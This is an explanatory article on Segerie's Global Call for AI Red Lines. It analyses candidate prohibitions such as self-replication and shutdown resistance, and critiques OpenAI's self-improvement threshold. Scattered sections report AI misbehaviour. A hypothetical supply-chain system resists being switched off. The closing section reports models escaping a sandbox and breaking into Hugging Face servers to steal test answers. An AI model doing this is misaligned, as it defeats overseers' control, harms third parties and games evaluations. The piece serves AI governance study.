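# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie on AI red lines and international governance

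## Who Segerie is and what the 2025 call for red lines asked

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is a researcher and policy advocate in Paris who works on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Segerie co-founded the non-profit Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in 2024 and directs it. Segerie also initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter published on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Its signatories ask governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on a set of banned uses and behaviors for all AI systems.

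Much of Segerie's other public work is teaching. Since 2022 Segerie has taught a course on the safety of general-purpose AI at ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm, two French graduate schools, which Segerie describes as the first university-accredited course of its kind in the EU. Segerie founded ML4Good the same year to run bootcamps for people who want to move into AI safety work. By Segerie's count, it has run more than twenty, in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Segerie also sits in the AI expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and helped draft the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. At CeSIA, which is small, seven people cover French policy, EU law and the international campaign.

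### What a red line is

On the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Because a red line allows no exceptions, it differs from ordinary regulation, in which an official weighs benefit against harm and may grant a permit. It is also more specific than a principle such as fairness, which everyone can endorse without giving anything up.

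A use red line prohibits people and organisations from using AI in certain ways. The usual example is mass surveillance: the rule forbids anyone to deploy a system to watch everyone in a public square, even if the system is technically able to do so. Segerie discussed this example in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 article published with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on the OECD's AI policy site.

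A behaviour red line is a prohibition on what an AI system itself may do or be able to do. One example is autonomous self-replication, in which a system makes and runs copies of itself without human authorisation. This can happen without any user intending harm, so punishing users would not stop it. The duty falls on the developer, who must show before release that the system will not cross the line even when told to. The joint article compares this to the safeguards against reactor meltdowns and against plane crashes caused by mechanical failure.

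The definition of a red line is somewhat loose. The campaign's example would forbid systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation, while the joint article emphasises actions that a system must never take. A model that can copy itself but reliably refuses to would break the campaign's version and might satisfy the article's. Anyone drafting a treaty would have to choose whether to prohibit the capability or the action.

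### The letter, clause by clause

The Global Call is fewer than two hundred words long. It first acknowledges that AI has "immense potential" to advance human wellbeing. It then warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and could make several risks worse: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment, and systematic violations of human rights.

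No set of prohibitions could cover everything on this list. None of the example red lines on the campaign's website deals with unemployment, and it is hard to see how one could, since jobs disappear through thousands of separate, lawful business decisions. The paragraph makes more sense as a description of the problem, which is how Segerie described most of the statement when answering critics online. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, signed the statement but wrote in *AI red lines* on launch day that he could not fully endorse the word "soon".

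The second paragraph is about control. The signatories write that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, yet developers and users keep giving them more autonomy to act in the world. The organisers placed most weight on the next point, that many experts, including some who build the technology, expect "meaningful human control" over AI to get harder to keep over the next few years. Losing that control might mean that people can't correct a system or switch it off.

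In the third paragraph, the signatories call for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines. A line is clear if two people with the same facts would agree on whether someone had crossed it, and verifiable if somebody other than the developer can check. The lines should also "build upon and enforce" existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments, so that every provider of advanced AI is accountable to shared thresholds. Segerie counts the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice among those frameworks. One way to carry out the clause, in Segerie's reading, is to harmonise the risk thresholds that companies have already written for themselves, which are the levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

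The demanding part of the letter is enforcement, which would turn companies' promises into obligations and also bind competitors that had promised nothing. Segerie contrasted this with other proposals more bluntly than the letter does. He said it would be an agreement between states, "not your local Californian regulation", and would set hard rules, whereas a weaker scheme would ask developers to run some tests "and call it a day".

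The letter names no specific red lines. Candidates appear only in the website's FAQ, with a note that the campaign endorses none in particular and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Segerie has given two reasons for leaving them out of the letter: including a specific prohibition would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and the core team could not agree on wording. Segerie judged some of the drafts to be worse than nothing. On this view, the exact terms have to be negotiated. Signing the Global Call therefore shows support for having red lines but reveals little about which ones the signatory would accept.

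The call's final sentence sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for governments to reach the agreement, with the red lines "operational" and "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place. The organisers argue that delay reduces the technical and political options for intervening. They point to a 2024 safety evaluation by Google DeepMind in which experts forecast when AI systems could become able to replicate and spread across the internet on their own. The earliest forecasts were for late 2025, and the median was 2027.

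Fifteen months is very little time for a treaty, and although the letter, taken at its word, called for working prohibitions by New Year 2027, the campaign's organizers were hoping for talks to begin. The Global Call's website gives the goal for the end of 2026 as either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that launches them. CeSIA's December 2025 funding proposal, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, ranked seven levels of success, with a UN resolution to begin negotiating at the top. In November 2026, neither prohibitions nor talks were in sight. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Paris Call, which six countries signed on 9 November, set no shared risk limits. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General was still asking states for safeguards within a year, according to the headline of Euronews'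 *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### Organisers, launch and signatories

CeSIA initiated the project and ran it with two co-organisers: The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre that Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty other groups joined as partners. The website lists Segerie and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society as lead organisers. The project took much longer than planned. Segerie recalled that some of the team thought ten days would be enough after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and that even his own, more cautious estimate was off by an order of magnitude.

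Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the letter on the morning of 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Later that week Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, brought it before the Security Council. The two have since become co-chairs of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, according to the speaker list in UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026).

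The organisers wanted signatories from outside computer science. Those who signed include Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Enrico Letta, the former prime minister of Italy. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu and the writers Yuval Noah Harari and Stephen Fry also signed. In *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, Armangau highlighted two serving members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University.

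Staff of the leading American laboratories signed as individuals, including OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not among the signatory organisations listed on the website, although the Chinese developer Z.ai is.

Published totals differ, partly because the list grew and partly because the sources count different things. The organisers gave the launch figures in their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025).

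| When | People | Organisations | Prize-winners | Former office-holders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 200+ | 70 | 10 Nobel | 9 heads of state or ministers | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| Soon after the launch | not given | not given | 11 Nobel | 9 heads of state and ministers | Segerie |
| December 2025 | not given | 90+ | 12 Nobel | 10 "heads of state" | CeSIA |
| Early 2026 | 200+ | not given | 12 Nobel | 10 "heads of state" | Segerie |
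| Mid-2026 | 300+ | 90+ | 15 Nobel or Turing | 11 heads of state and ministers | Global Call for AI Red Lines |

The joint OECD article gives a lower figure for organisations at launch, "more than 50+". CeSIA's funding proposal and Segerie's CV both mention ten former heads of state, but the campaign's own category has always included ministers, such as Yanis Varoufakis, a former finance minister of Greece. The number of prize-winners goes from 12 to 15 only because the higher figure adds three people who hold a Turing Award but no Nobel (Bengio, Yao and Joseph Sifakis) to the twelve whom the website credits with a Nobel. Nine of those twelve won the prize themselves. The other three led or served organisations that won it, one at the chemical weapons watchdog and two at the UN's climate panel. The growth after December 2025 was in the overall number of people.

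### Two precedents

The organisers present the letter as a continuation of earlier work, and two earlier texts matter most for its content. One is the Universal Guidelines for AI, which a civil-society coalition called The Public Voice released in Brussels on 23 October 2018. By then, more than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed its twelve principles, according to EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018). The guidelines come from the field of privacy and human rights. The explanatory notes to The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argue for a ban on governments giving citizens a single overall score, which is effectively a red line on how AI is used. The guidelines also contain a "termination obligation" to shut down a system if people can no longer control it. Segerie's campaign took one of its example red lines directly from that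 obligation.

The other came from AI scientists. On 10 and 11 March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, held its second session in Beijing. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 24 signatories, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, including Bengio, Yao, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. It proposed five behaviour red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might do any of these things. The scientists took the list to senior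 Chinese officials the next day, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the hosts' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The Global Call groups these two traditions together, which helps explain how a human rights lawyer and an AI researcher worried about runaway systems could both sign it.

### Why the letter does not mention extinction

The Global Call describes the risks less starkly than the Beijing scientists did, who wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Some readers who otherwise welcomed the Call said they were disappointed that it never mentions human extinction, the risk that many of the campaign's supporters in AI safety fear most.

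Segerie replied that the team had hesitated for a long time before deliberately leaving the word out. Including it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and the team wanted the broadest and most influential coalition available. Segerie also argued that losing meaningful human control comes before most of the worst cases, including extinction, so an agreement that prevents the loss of control also prevents what would follow. Early signatories had told the team that policymakers find control the more concrete idea.

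The claim about signatures is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can rerun the campaign with the word included. The Beijing statement is a weak test because its hosts had gathered scientists and governance experts and were not trying to get presidents to sign. The argument about control mostly holds. It fails when a person uses a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen, but Segerie said "most", and the letter lists engineered pandemics separately.

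The letter doesn't convey how much the risks differ in scale. It mentions unemployment and loss of control a few lines apart, and a minister reading it wouldn't learn that some of the signatories think loss of control could kill everyone. Another reader worried that leaving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) off the list of examples might make the subject look unserious. Segerie answered that a red line on self-improvement would cover the systems that lead up to superintelligence, but this doesn't address how the omission might look to readers.

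Segerie does discuss the risk of human extinction elsewhere. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that humanity should not have to accept "a substantial risk of extinction" because developers do not fully understand what they are building. When critics pressed for firmer proposals after the launch, Segerie offered "more aggressive" red lines, including a ban on deploying any system with "a non-trivial probability of killing everyone". A panel of experts chosen by an international institution would estimate that probability.

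## What would be banned, and how a line could be drawn

The FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines now lists ten candidate red lines, six on uses and four on behaviours, but the campaign still formally endorses none of them.

| Type | Candidate line | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Killing people without meaningful human control |
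| Use | Mass surveillance | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Use | Human impersonation | Systems that pass as human without disclosure |
| Use | Children's safety | Generating sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Use | Superhuman persuasion | Manipulating large populations with better-than-expert persuasion |
| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
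| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help anyone develop them |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Systems that nobody can shut down once control is lost |

The list is still changing. It had eight entries in October 2025, and the organisers have since added children's safety and persuasion and specified which cyberattacks they meant. They report that six areas of risk, including these two, came up independently at every workshop, but this is weaker evidence of consensus because they convened the workshops themselves.

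### From clear cases to a line

Segerie's article with Russell, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes how to make a vague prohibition testable. Drafters first mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then work through the cases in between until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. The burden of proof passes to developers only after this is done.

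The article's hard example is power-seeking, which Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define as a tendency to keep options open and gather resources, whatever the goal. They imagine an AI system that manages a supply chain. It lines up backup suppliers, prefers to have its own computers, and resists being switched off at busy times. The same reasoning produces both the backup suppliers, which are good management, and the resistance to being switched off, which is alarming. The joint article suggests forbidding actions that give a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Installing useful software could meet that description, so the rule depends almost entirely on how "substantially" is interpreted, with a list of special cases as the fallback.

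Self-replication is the article's easier example, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

Russell, Prestes and colleagues (2025) had already proposed some tests for choosing among candidates in a World Economic Forum article, *AI red lines: the opportunities and challenges of setting limits*. They ask that a red line be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They admit that some of their own nine candidates fail these tests. For instance, advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because how much an answer helps depends on what the person asking already knows and intends.

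### Self-replication and self-improvement

The campaign would ban the development and release of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon described the danger in a 2024 essay, *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*. If renting a chip to run the model costs a dollar an hour, a system that earns more than that can pay to keep itself running and then to run copies. If it can also adapt, the copies that spread will be those that hide best or resist deletion, whatever the original was built to do. They put the chance that a system able to do all this would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%.

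One commenter thought the threat overrated, arguing that a self-replicating system would operate on the fringes of society, with people constantly hunting it, and would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories on far less computing power to stay relevant. The commenter worried more about the millions of models that companies deploy on purpose, some of them for sensitive work. That is a good reason not to rely on a replication ban alone, but a weaker reason to drop the ban. The commenter agreed that replication by a superintelligence would be terrible, and by then it would be too late to start negotiating.

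Replication may be harder to define than the joint article suggests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it strictly. The system must deploy a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the model, its software and everything needed to run it. A system that does this against orders has clearly crossed the line, while a program that restarts on the same machine clearly hasn't. But in one of the report's own tests, an AI agent has to keep a service running as demand rises and falls, and a competent engineer would do that by starting another copy. If the operator asked for a reliable service and never mentioned copies, it is unclear whether anyone authorised them.

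Another commenter on the 2024 essay described a harder case, in which a company lets its AI rent more servers and start more instances of itself as profits grow, but keeps the power to shut them down. Each step is ordinary business, and the commenter saw no obvious point at which to stop the expansion.

"Copy" is fairly clear, but "authorised" is harder to define. Drafters could solve much of this problem by requiring a named person to approve each new machine, or a maximum number of copies. The article's claim therefore mostly holds for replication.

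It does not hold for self-improvement, which the article and the campaign both put in the same red line. Laboratories already use AI to build AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed session in London in December 2025, where experts discussed banning models from updating their own weights (the numbers learned in training) while in use. An inspector could test for that, but the ban would not cover a model that designs its successor. An AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete the line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the runaway improvement people fear.

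Models have quickly improved at the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. In tests described in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute added that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain and keep new computing resources, and that it had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Segerie similarly said in autumn 2025 that earlier experiments had shown replication was possible in principle, but that systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet.

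In a later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they examined support opposite conclusions. This is less sceptical than it sounds, since the rating concerns the quality of the evidence and covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

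In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves on small devices, and that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers* that models with under 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, though none could earn money or rewrite its own plans.

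The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on what the campaign means by "capable of." If success in a laboratory counts, the ban may soon cover models that companies already sell, if it doesn't now. If a model must succeed on the open internet against people trying to stop it, current models probably still fall short.

### Lethal autonomous weapons

The campaign's red line on weapons would ban using a weapon system to kill a person "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". One fear is that machines will choose whom to kill and nobody will be held responsible for their mistakes. Another is escalation. Experts at the London session worried that a system could misread an adversary's move and respond before a human could step in.

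A drone that picks out a person and attacks without anyone's approval clearly crosses the line, while a missile that a soldier aims and fires clearly does not. The difficult case is an officer who has a few seconds to approve a target that software has chosen. The Future Society reports that participants doubted whether anyone could verify that such an officer was exercising judgment and not "rubber-stamping". A treaty could require a minimum review time, or require the officer to look at the underlying evidence, but a tired officer can still approve the target without thinking about it.

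This line is also hard to apply universally. Russell and colleagues offer a candidate red line against physical attacks on humans, with a possible exception for authorised military systems that comply with the laws of war. The campaign's definition of a red line allows no exceptions, so any flexibility would have to come from how states define "meaningful".

Military AI is already in the grey area. McGill University's *AI red lines: who sets the limits in national security?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the management scholar Emmanuelle Vaast, who notes that models are increasingly able to analyse intelligence, prioritise targets and recommend actions. She was responding to Anthropic's refusal, in early 2026, to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of citizens, which put a $200 million contract at risk. The dispute suggests that at least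 one large customer wanted to keep the option, though it doesn't show whether the weapons would work. Ranking targets is technically close to choosing one, and the difference depends on how carefully a person checks.

### Systems that cannot be shut down

The termination principle would ban developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". It comes from the termination obligation in the Universal Guidelines, which applies to whoever runs a system once control fails. The campaign's version applies earlier, to whoever develops the system.

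The principle would work better with an earlier trigger than loss of control, such as a system ignoring an instruction to stop. The *Q&A* (2026) from IST, a security think tank, defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. By that definition, an operator who can still switch the system off has not lost control, which makes the principle nearly circular.

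"Terminated" is also complicated, because cutting power to a system that balances an electricity grid might harm people, unlike cutting power to a chatbot. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes safe interruption from simply terminating a model, and calls for a safe transition, containment of the damage and preservation of evidence. One reader of the campaign's launch post objected that some industrial control systems are designed never to turn off. Another replied that in practice someone can stop any of today's systems with a few commands or by cutting the power.

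That answer works for a system on known servers, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can switch off every copy. A strict reading of the principle would therefore forbid the open release of any model that might escape control. Segerie might accept this, since the 2024 essay calls open source "a severe threat". The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed the Global Call, publishes the weights of its models and presumably reads the principle differently.

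The evidence that systems resist shutdown is mixed. Uuk and colleagues rate self-preservation as "weakly plausible" because experiments have found signs of it, but only in narrow and rather artificial settings. For this principle, the location of a model's copies may matter more than its motives.

### Large-scale superhuman persuasion

The newest of the four lines is crossed when someone uses a system whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" to manipulate large populations simultaneously. The campaign's examples are disinformation tailored to each reader and coordinated operations against elections.

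A government that secretly runs millions of personalised conversations to swing a foreign vote would meet both conditions. An AI debating tutor that beats champions would meet only the first. Some cases fall in between, such as a public health service whose openly labelled chatbot persuades hesitant parents to vaccinate their children better than any doctor could. Most people wouldn't call that manipulation, but the chatbot might be as persuasive as the government's covert campaign and reach as many people.

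The experts in London discussed a stricter version, which would keep a system off the market if it just showed the ability to shift beliefs or create emotional attachment on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy. This would bind developers before any misuse occurred, but it would also ban the vaccination chatbot. The experts struggled to define "material" manipulation, and they noted that psychological harm is often delayed and hard to trace to one system. Their most useful suggestion was to look for hidden loyalty, where a system covertly serves its provider while users believe it is serving them. Investigators can check instructions and training records for this without measuring anyone's state of mind.

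Uuk and colleagues also rate the evidence on persuasion as "weakly plausible", again for systems up to mid-2025 and from a narrow set of experiments. A regulator would need investigations as well as tests, because trials can show whether a model out-argues experts but not that somebody is running a covert campaign on a whole population.

### Habryka's objection

In October 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Segerie that the Global Call was close to empty. He had read the website looking for an actual red line and found none. He argued that without one, the letter amounted to asking governments to govern AI well, which nobody opposes.

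The examples in the FAQ did not change Habryka's mind, because he takes a red line to be an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action once somebody crosses it. AI already assists mass surveillance and passes for human, and models improve gradually on replication tests, with no natural stopping point. Habryka then wrote three deliberately bad red lines in the campaign's style, against AI that threatens many jobs, AI that spreads inaccuracies, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He argued that if these fitted the format as well as the real ones did, the format excluded nothing. He also predicted conflict once signatories found out they had endorsed different things.

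Segerie replied that naming red lines would have made the letter fail or, with the wrong wording, done harm. Segerie added that Habryka had overlooked how much the letter does specify, but conceded that red lines on behaviour have a "relatively problematic" grey area and that the negotiations could be painful. In another discussion, Segerie had described red lines to date as "largely vague" and not yet implementable.

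Segerie could have answered the three parodies better by pointing out that they fail the tests Russell and colleagues had published that March. Many people accept machines taking over jobs, and countries disagree about what counts as propaganda. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches passes easily. But the same tests also count against several of the campaign's own examples, including the one on weapons of mass destruction, so Habryka's complaint is still partly right. The campaign's list doesn't distinguish its real red lines from topics that still need one.

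Habryka is mostly right about the letter. The defence that it was a first step is reasonable as long as a second step follows.

### Arbitrary thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

Segerie said that AI lacks natural stopping points, but so do aviation and nuclear power. Regulators in those fields chose a limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year for a given plane or plant. Segerie argued that they could have set it ten times higher or lower, and that the important thing is to have a threshold.

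The nuclear power figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year is right, but it is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to the reactor core. Radioactivity from a damaged core can stay inside the building, as it largely did at Three Mile Island in 1979. The benchmark for a large early release of radioactivity, which is closer to what most people mean by catastrophe, is ten times stricter. Both are goals that guide regulators' decisions, so a plant that exceeds one does not automatically have to close.

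Aviation rules work differently. American and European guidance asks that any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The European regulators explain how they got there. They wanted all such system failures together to cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours, and they assumed about a hundred possible failure conditions per aircraft. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would then have a yearly risk of

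$$3{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 3 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about 3 in 10,000. Segerie's figure is therefore in the right region for the whole aircraft, though it appears nowhere in the rule. The guidance also supports the larger point, because the regulators describe their assumption of a hundred failure conditions as arbitrary.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. Engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from component failure rates and decades of accident records. AI has nothing similar, so a regulator that set a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 could not tell which systems met it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing AI thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

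The number would also be far too lax for the worst case. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths a year, which no regulator would tolerate from aircraft.

The argument for having some fixed threshold, even a crude one, still holds. A former researcher at a leading laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another interviewee worried that lines set too early could handicap beneficial work. Usable thresholds for AI will probably be testable capabilities, and Segerie wants a technical body to revise the details as the science improves.

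### Whether to ban superintelligence itself

When Habryka pressed for specifics, Segerie offered stricter lines than those in the FAQ. One was the ban on systems with a non-trivial chance of killing everyone. Another, taken from a letter associated with the Vatican, would ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably. The other two were the "Critical" thresholds for automated AI research and cyberattack in OpenAI's own safety policy.

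The reader who wanted superintelligence on the public list also had a practical reason. If AI systems surpass humans as far as humans surpass animals, separate bans on weapons or copying may not contain them. Segerie replied that the self-improvement line covers the precursors to superintelligence, but this did not satisfy the reader. Laboratories already use AI to write code and run evaluations, so the line would have to target fully autonomous research, and a company could get around that by having a person approve the AI's proposals. The reader suggested drawing the line at a dangerous level of ability on long real-world tasks, however the system acquired it.

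The reader's objection is stronger than Segerie's answer. The line, as the campaign words it, forbids significant self-improvement "without explicit human authorization". Executives who approve an automated research programme have given that authorisation, so their company could develop superintelligence without crossing the line.

A direct ban on superintelligence would still need a line on precursors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, opens with a flat prohibition on superintelligence. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, the same article also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it. "Materially" has the same problem as "substantially" in the definition of power-seeking. Segerie is right that any ban has to stop something earlier than superintelligence. To do that,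 the campaign's self-improvement line would need a limit that a company cannot waive by giving itself permission.

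## Why company promises fall short, and what the EU Code of Practice adds

Most leading AI companies have already published limits. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company could reduce them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below those thresholds. Developers set out the thresholds, and what they will do on reaching them, in safety frameworks. OpenAI restated its commitment before the next summit, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

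Segerie counts the Seoul pledges as progress because a treaty could build on them, but argues that they need to become binding. Nothing stops a company from setting its thresholds too high to matter, or from setting none. A company that stops at a sensible threshold loses ground to rivals that continue. Each company can foresee this, so each has a reason to loosen its limits first, even if all would prefer that everyone stop. Segerie therefore wants enforced thresholds that are the same for every developer.

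Segerie's criticism of company promises extends to Anthropic, the company he trusts most. He thinks the field is better off with Anthropic in the lead, but he wrote in 2026 that it had given up the second version of its safety policy, and with it any guarantee that it would stick to its thresholds on dangerous capabilities.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement

Segerie has examined one company limit in detail. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

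For self-improvement, Critical means a model can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

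In October 2025 Segerie offered this threshold to Habryka as an example of a firm red line. By May 2026 he thought much less of it. Segerie (2026), in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued first that it comes too late. Suppose that "several months" means six, and that research jumps straight from normal speed to five times normal and stays there. The company then gets

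$$6 \text{ months} \times 5 = 30 \text{ months}$$

of progress at the 2024 pace before it has to stop, which Segerie rounds up to three years. A gradual acceleration would add more, because months at two, three or four times normal speed don't count towards the trigger. Anthropic, he notes, used a doubling. The first sign is hardly an earlier warning, since a model that already does research better than the best humans is the thing people are worried about.

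Segerie's second complaint is that nobody can measure OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or give a test for a superhuman research scientist. In its own example, OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released o3 in April 2025. The o1 preview came about 14 weeks before o3's announcement and about 31 weeks before its release, so a fifth of the time could be anywhere from three to six weeks.

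Segerie adds that even the best-measured trend in AI progress is very uncertain. The research group Epoch AI's estimate of how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for training ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Segerie suggests that measurement error might hide a fivefold acceleration. This slightly overstates the problem, since the top of the range is only about three times the bottom. But Epoch had years of data, while OpenAI would have to judge any acceleration from a few months' worth.

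Vague promises have caused trouble at OpenAI before. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. People who knew the team's work later told reporters that the team received far less, and that nobody had settled whether the 20% was a yearly figure or a total over four years.

The third complaint is that OpenAI assesses its own work. An internal group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI brought in outside evaluators, including government institutes, for biology and cyberattacks, but according to Segerie it had none for self-improvement.

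The last is what Segerie calls an escape hatch. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. These conditions, which Segerie mentions only in a footnote, are better than nothing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful serious competitor. By including it, OpenAI comes close to admitting that Segerie's argument about rivals is correct.

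Segerie proposes instead that development halt once METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a time horizon of two months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would decide whether a model had reached the threshold. Segerie admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary, and in spring 2026 he hoped that it left about two years to prepare.

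This is an improvement, because two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed the line. Testing would still be expensive, because somebody has to design tasks that take skilled people two months and then pay such people to do them for comparison. A model might also speed up research enormously by doing thousands of short tasks well, without reaching the limit.

### The limits under pressure in 2026

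Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for the Pentagon is the clearest case of a company keeping a limit to its own detriment. It suggests that competition does not always make companies abandon such limits.

The case is less damaging to Segerie's argument than it first appears. Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon could turn to other companies. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said it had kept similar limits. Anthropic's restrictions were also red lines on how its models are used, which a company can hold by turning down one customer. Segerie's argument is mainly about limits on what models are able to do, and a company that held back its own models' abilities could lose its place among the leaders.

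OpenAI faced a test of that kind in the summer. On 20 July it disclosed that it had suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI had restored access after adding monitoring and replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the monitoring missed to be minor.

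A day later OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of hacking ability, two of its models had escaped onto the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had left the new safeguards off to measure what the models could do. That is a defensible way to run a test, but it meant that the safeguards OpenAI had just called adequate did nothing to prevent its most serious incident.

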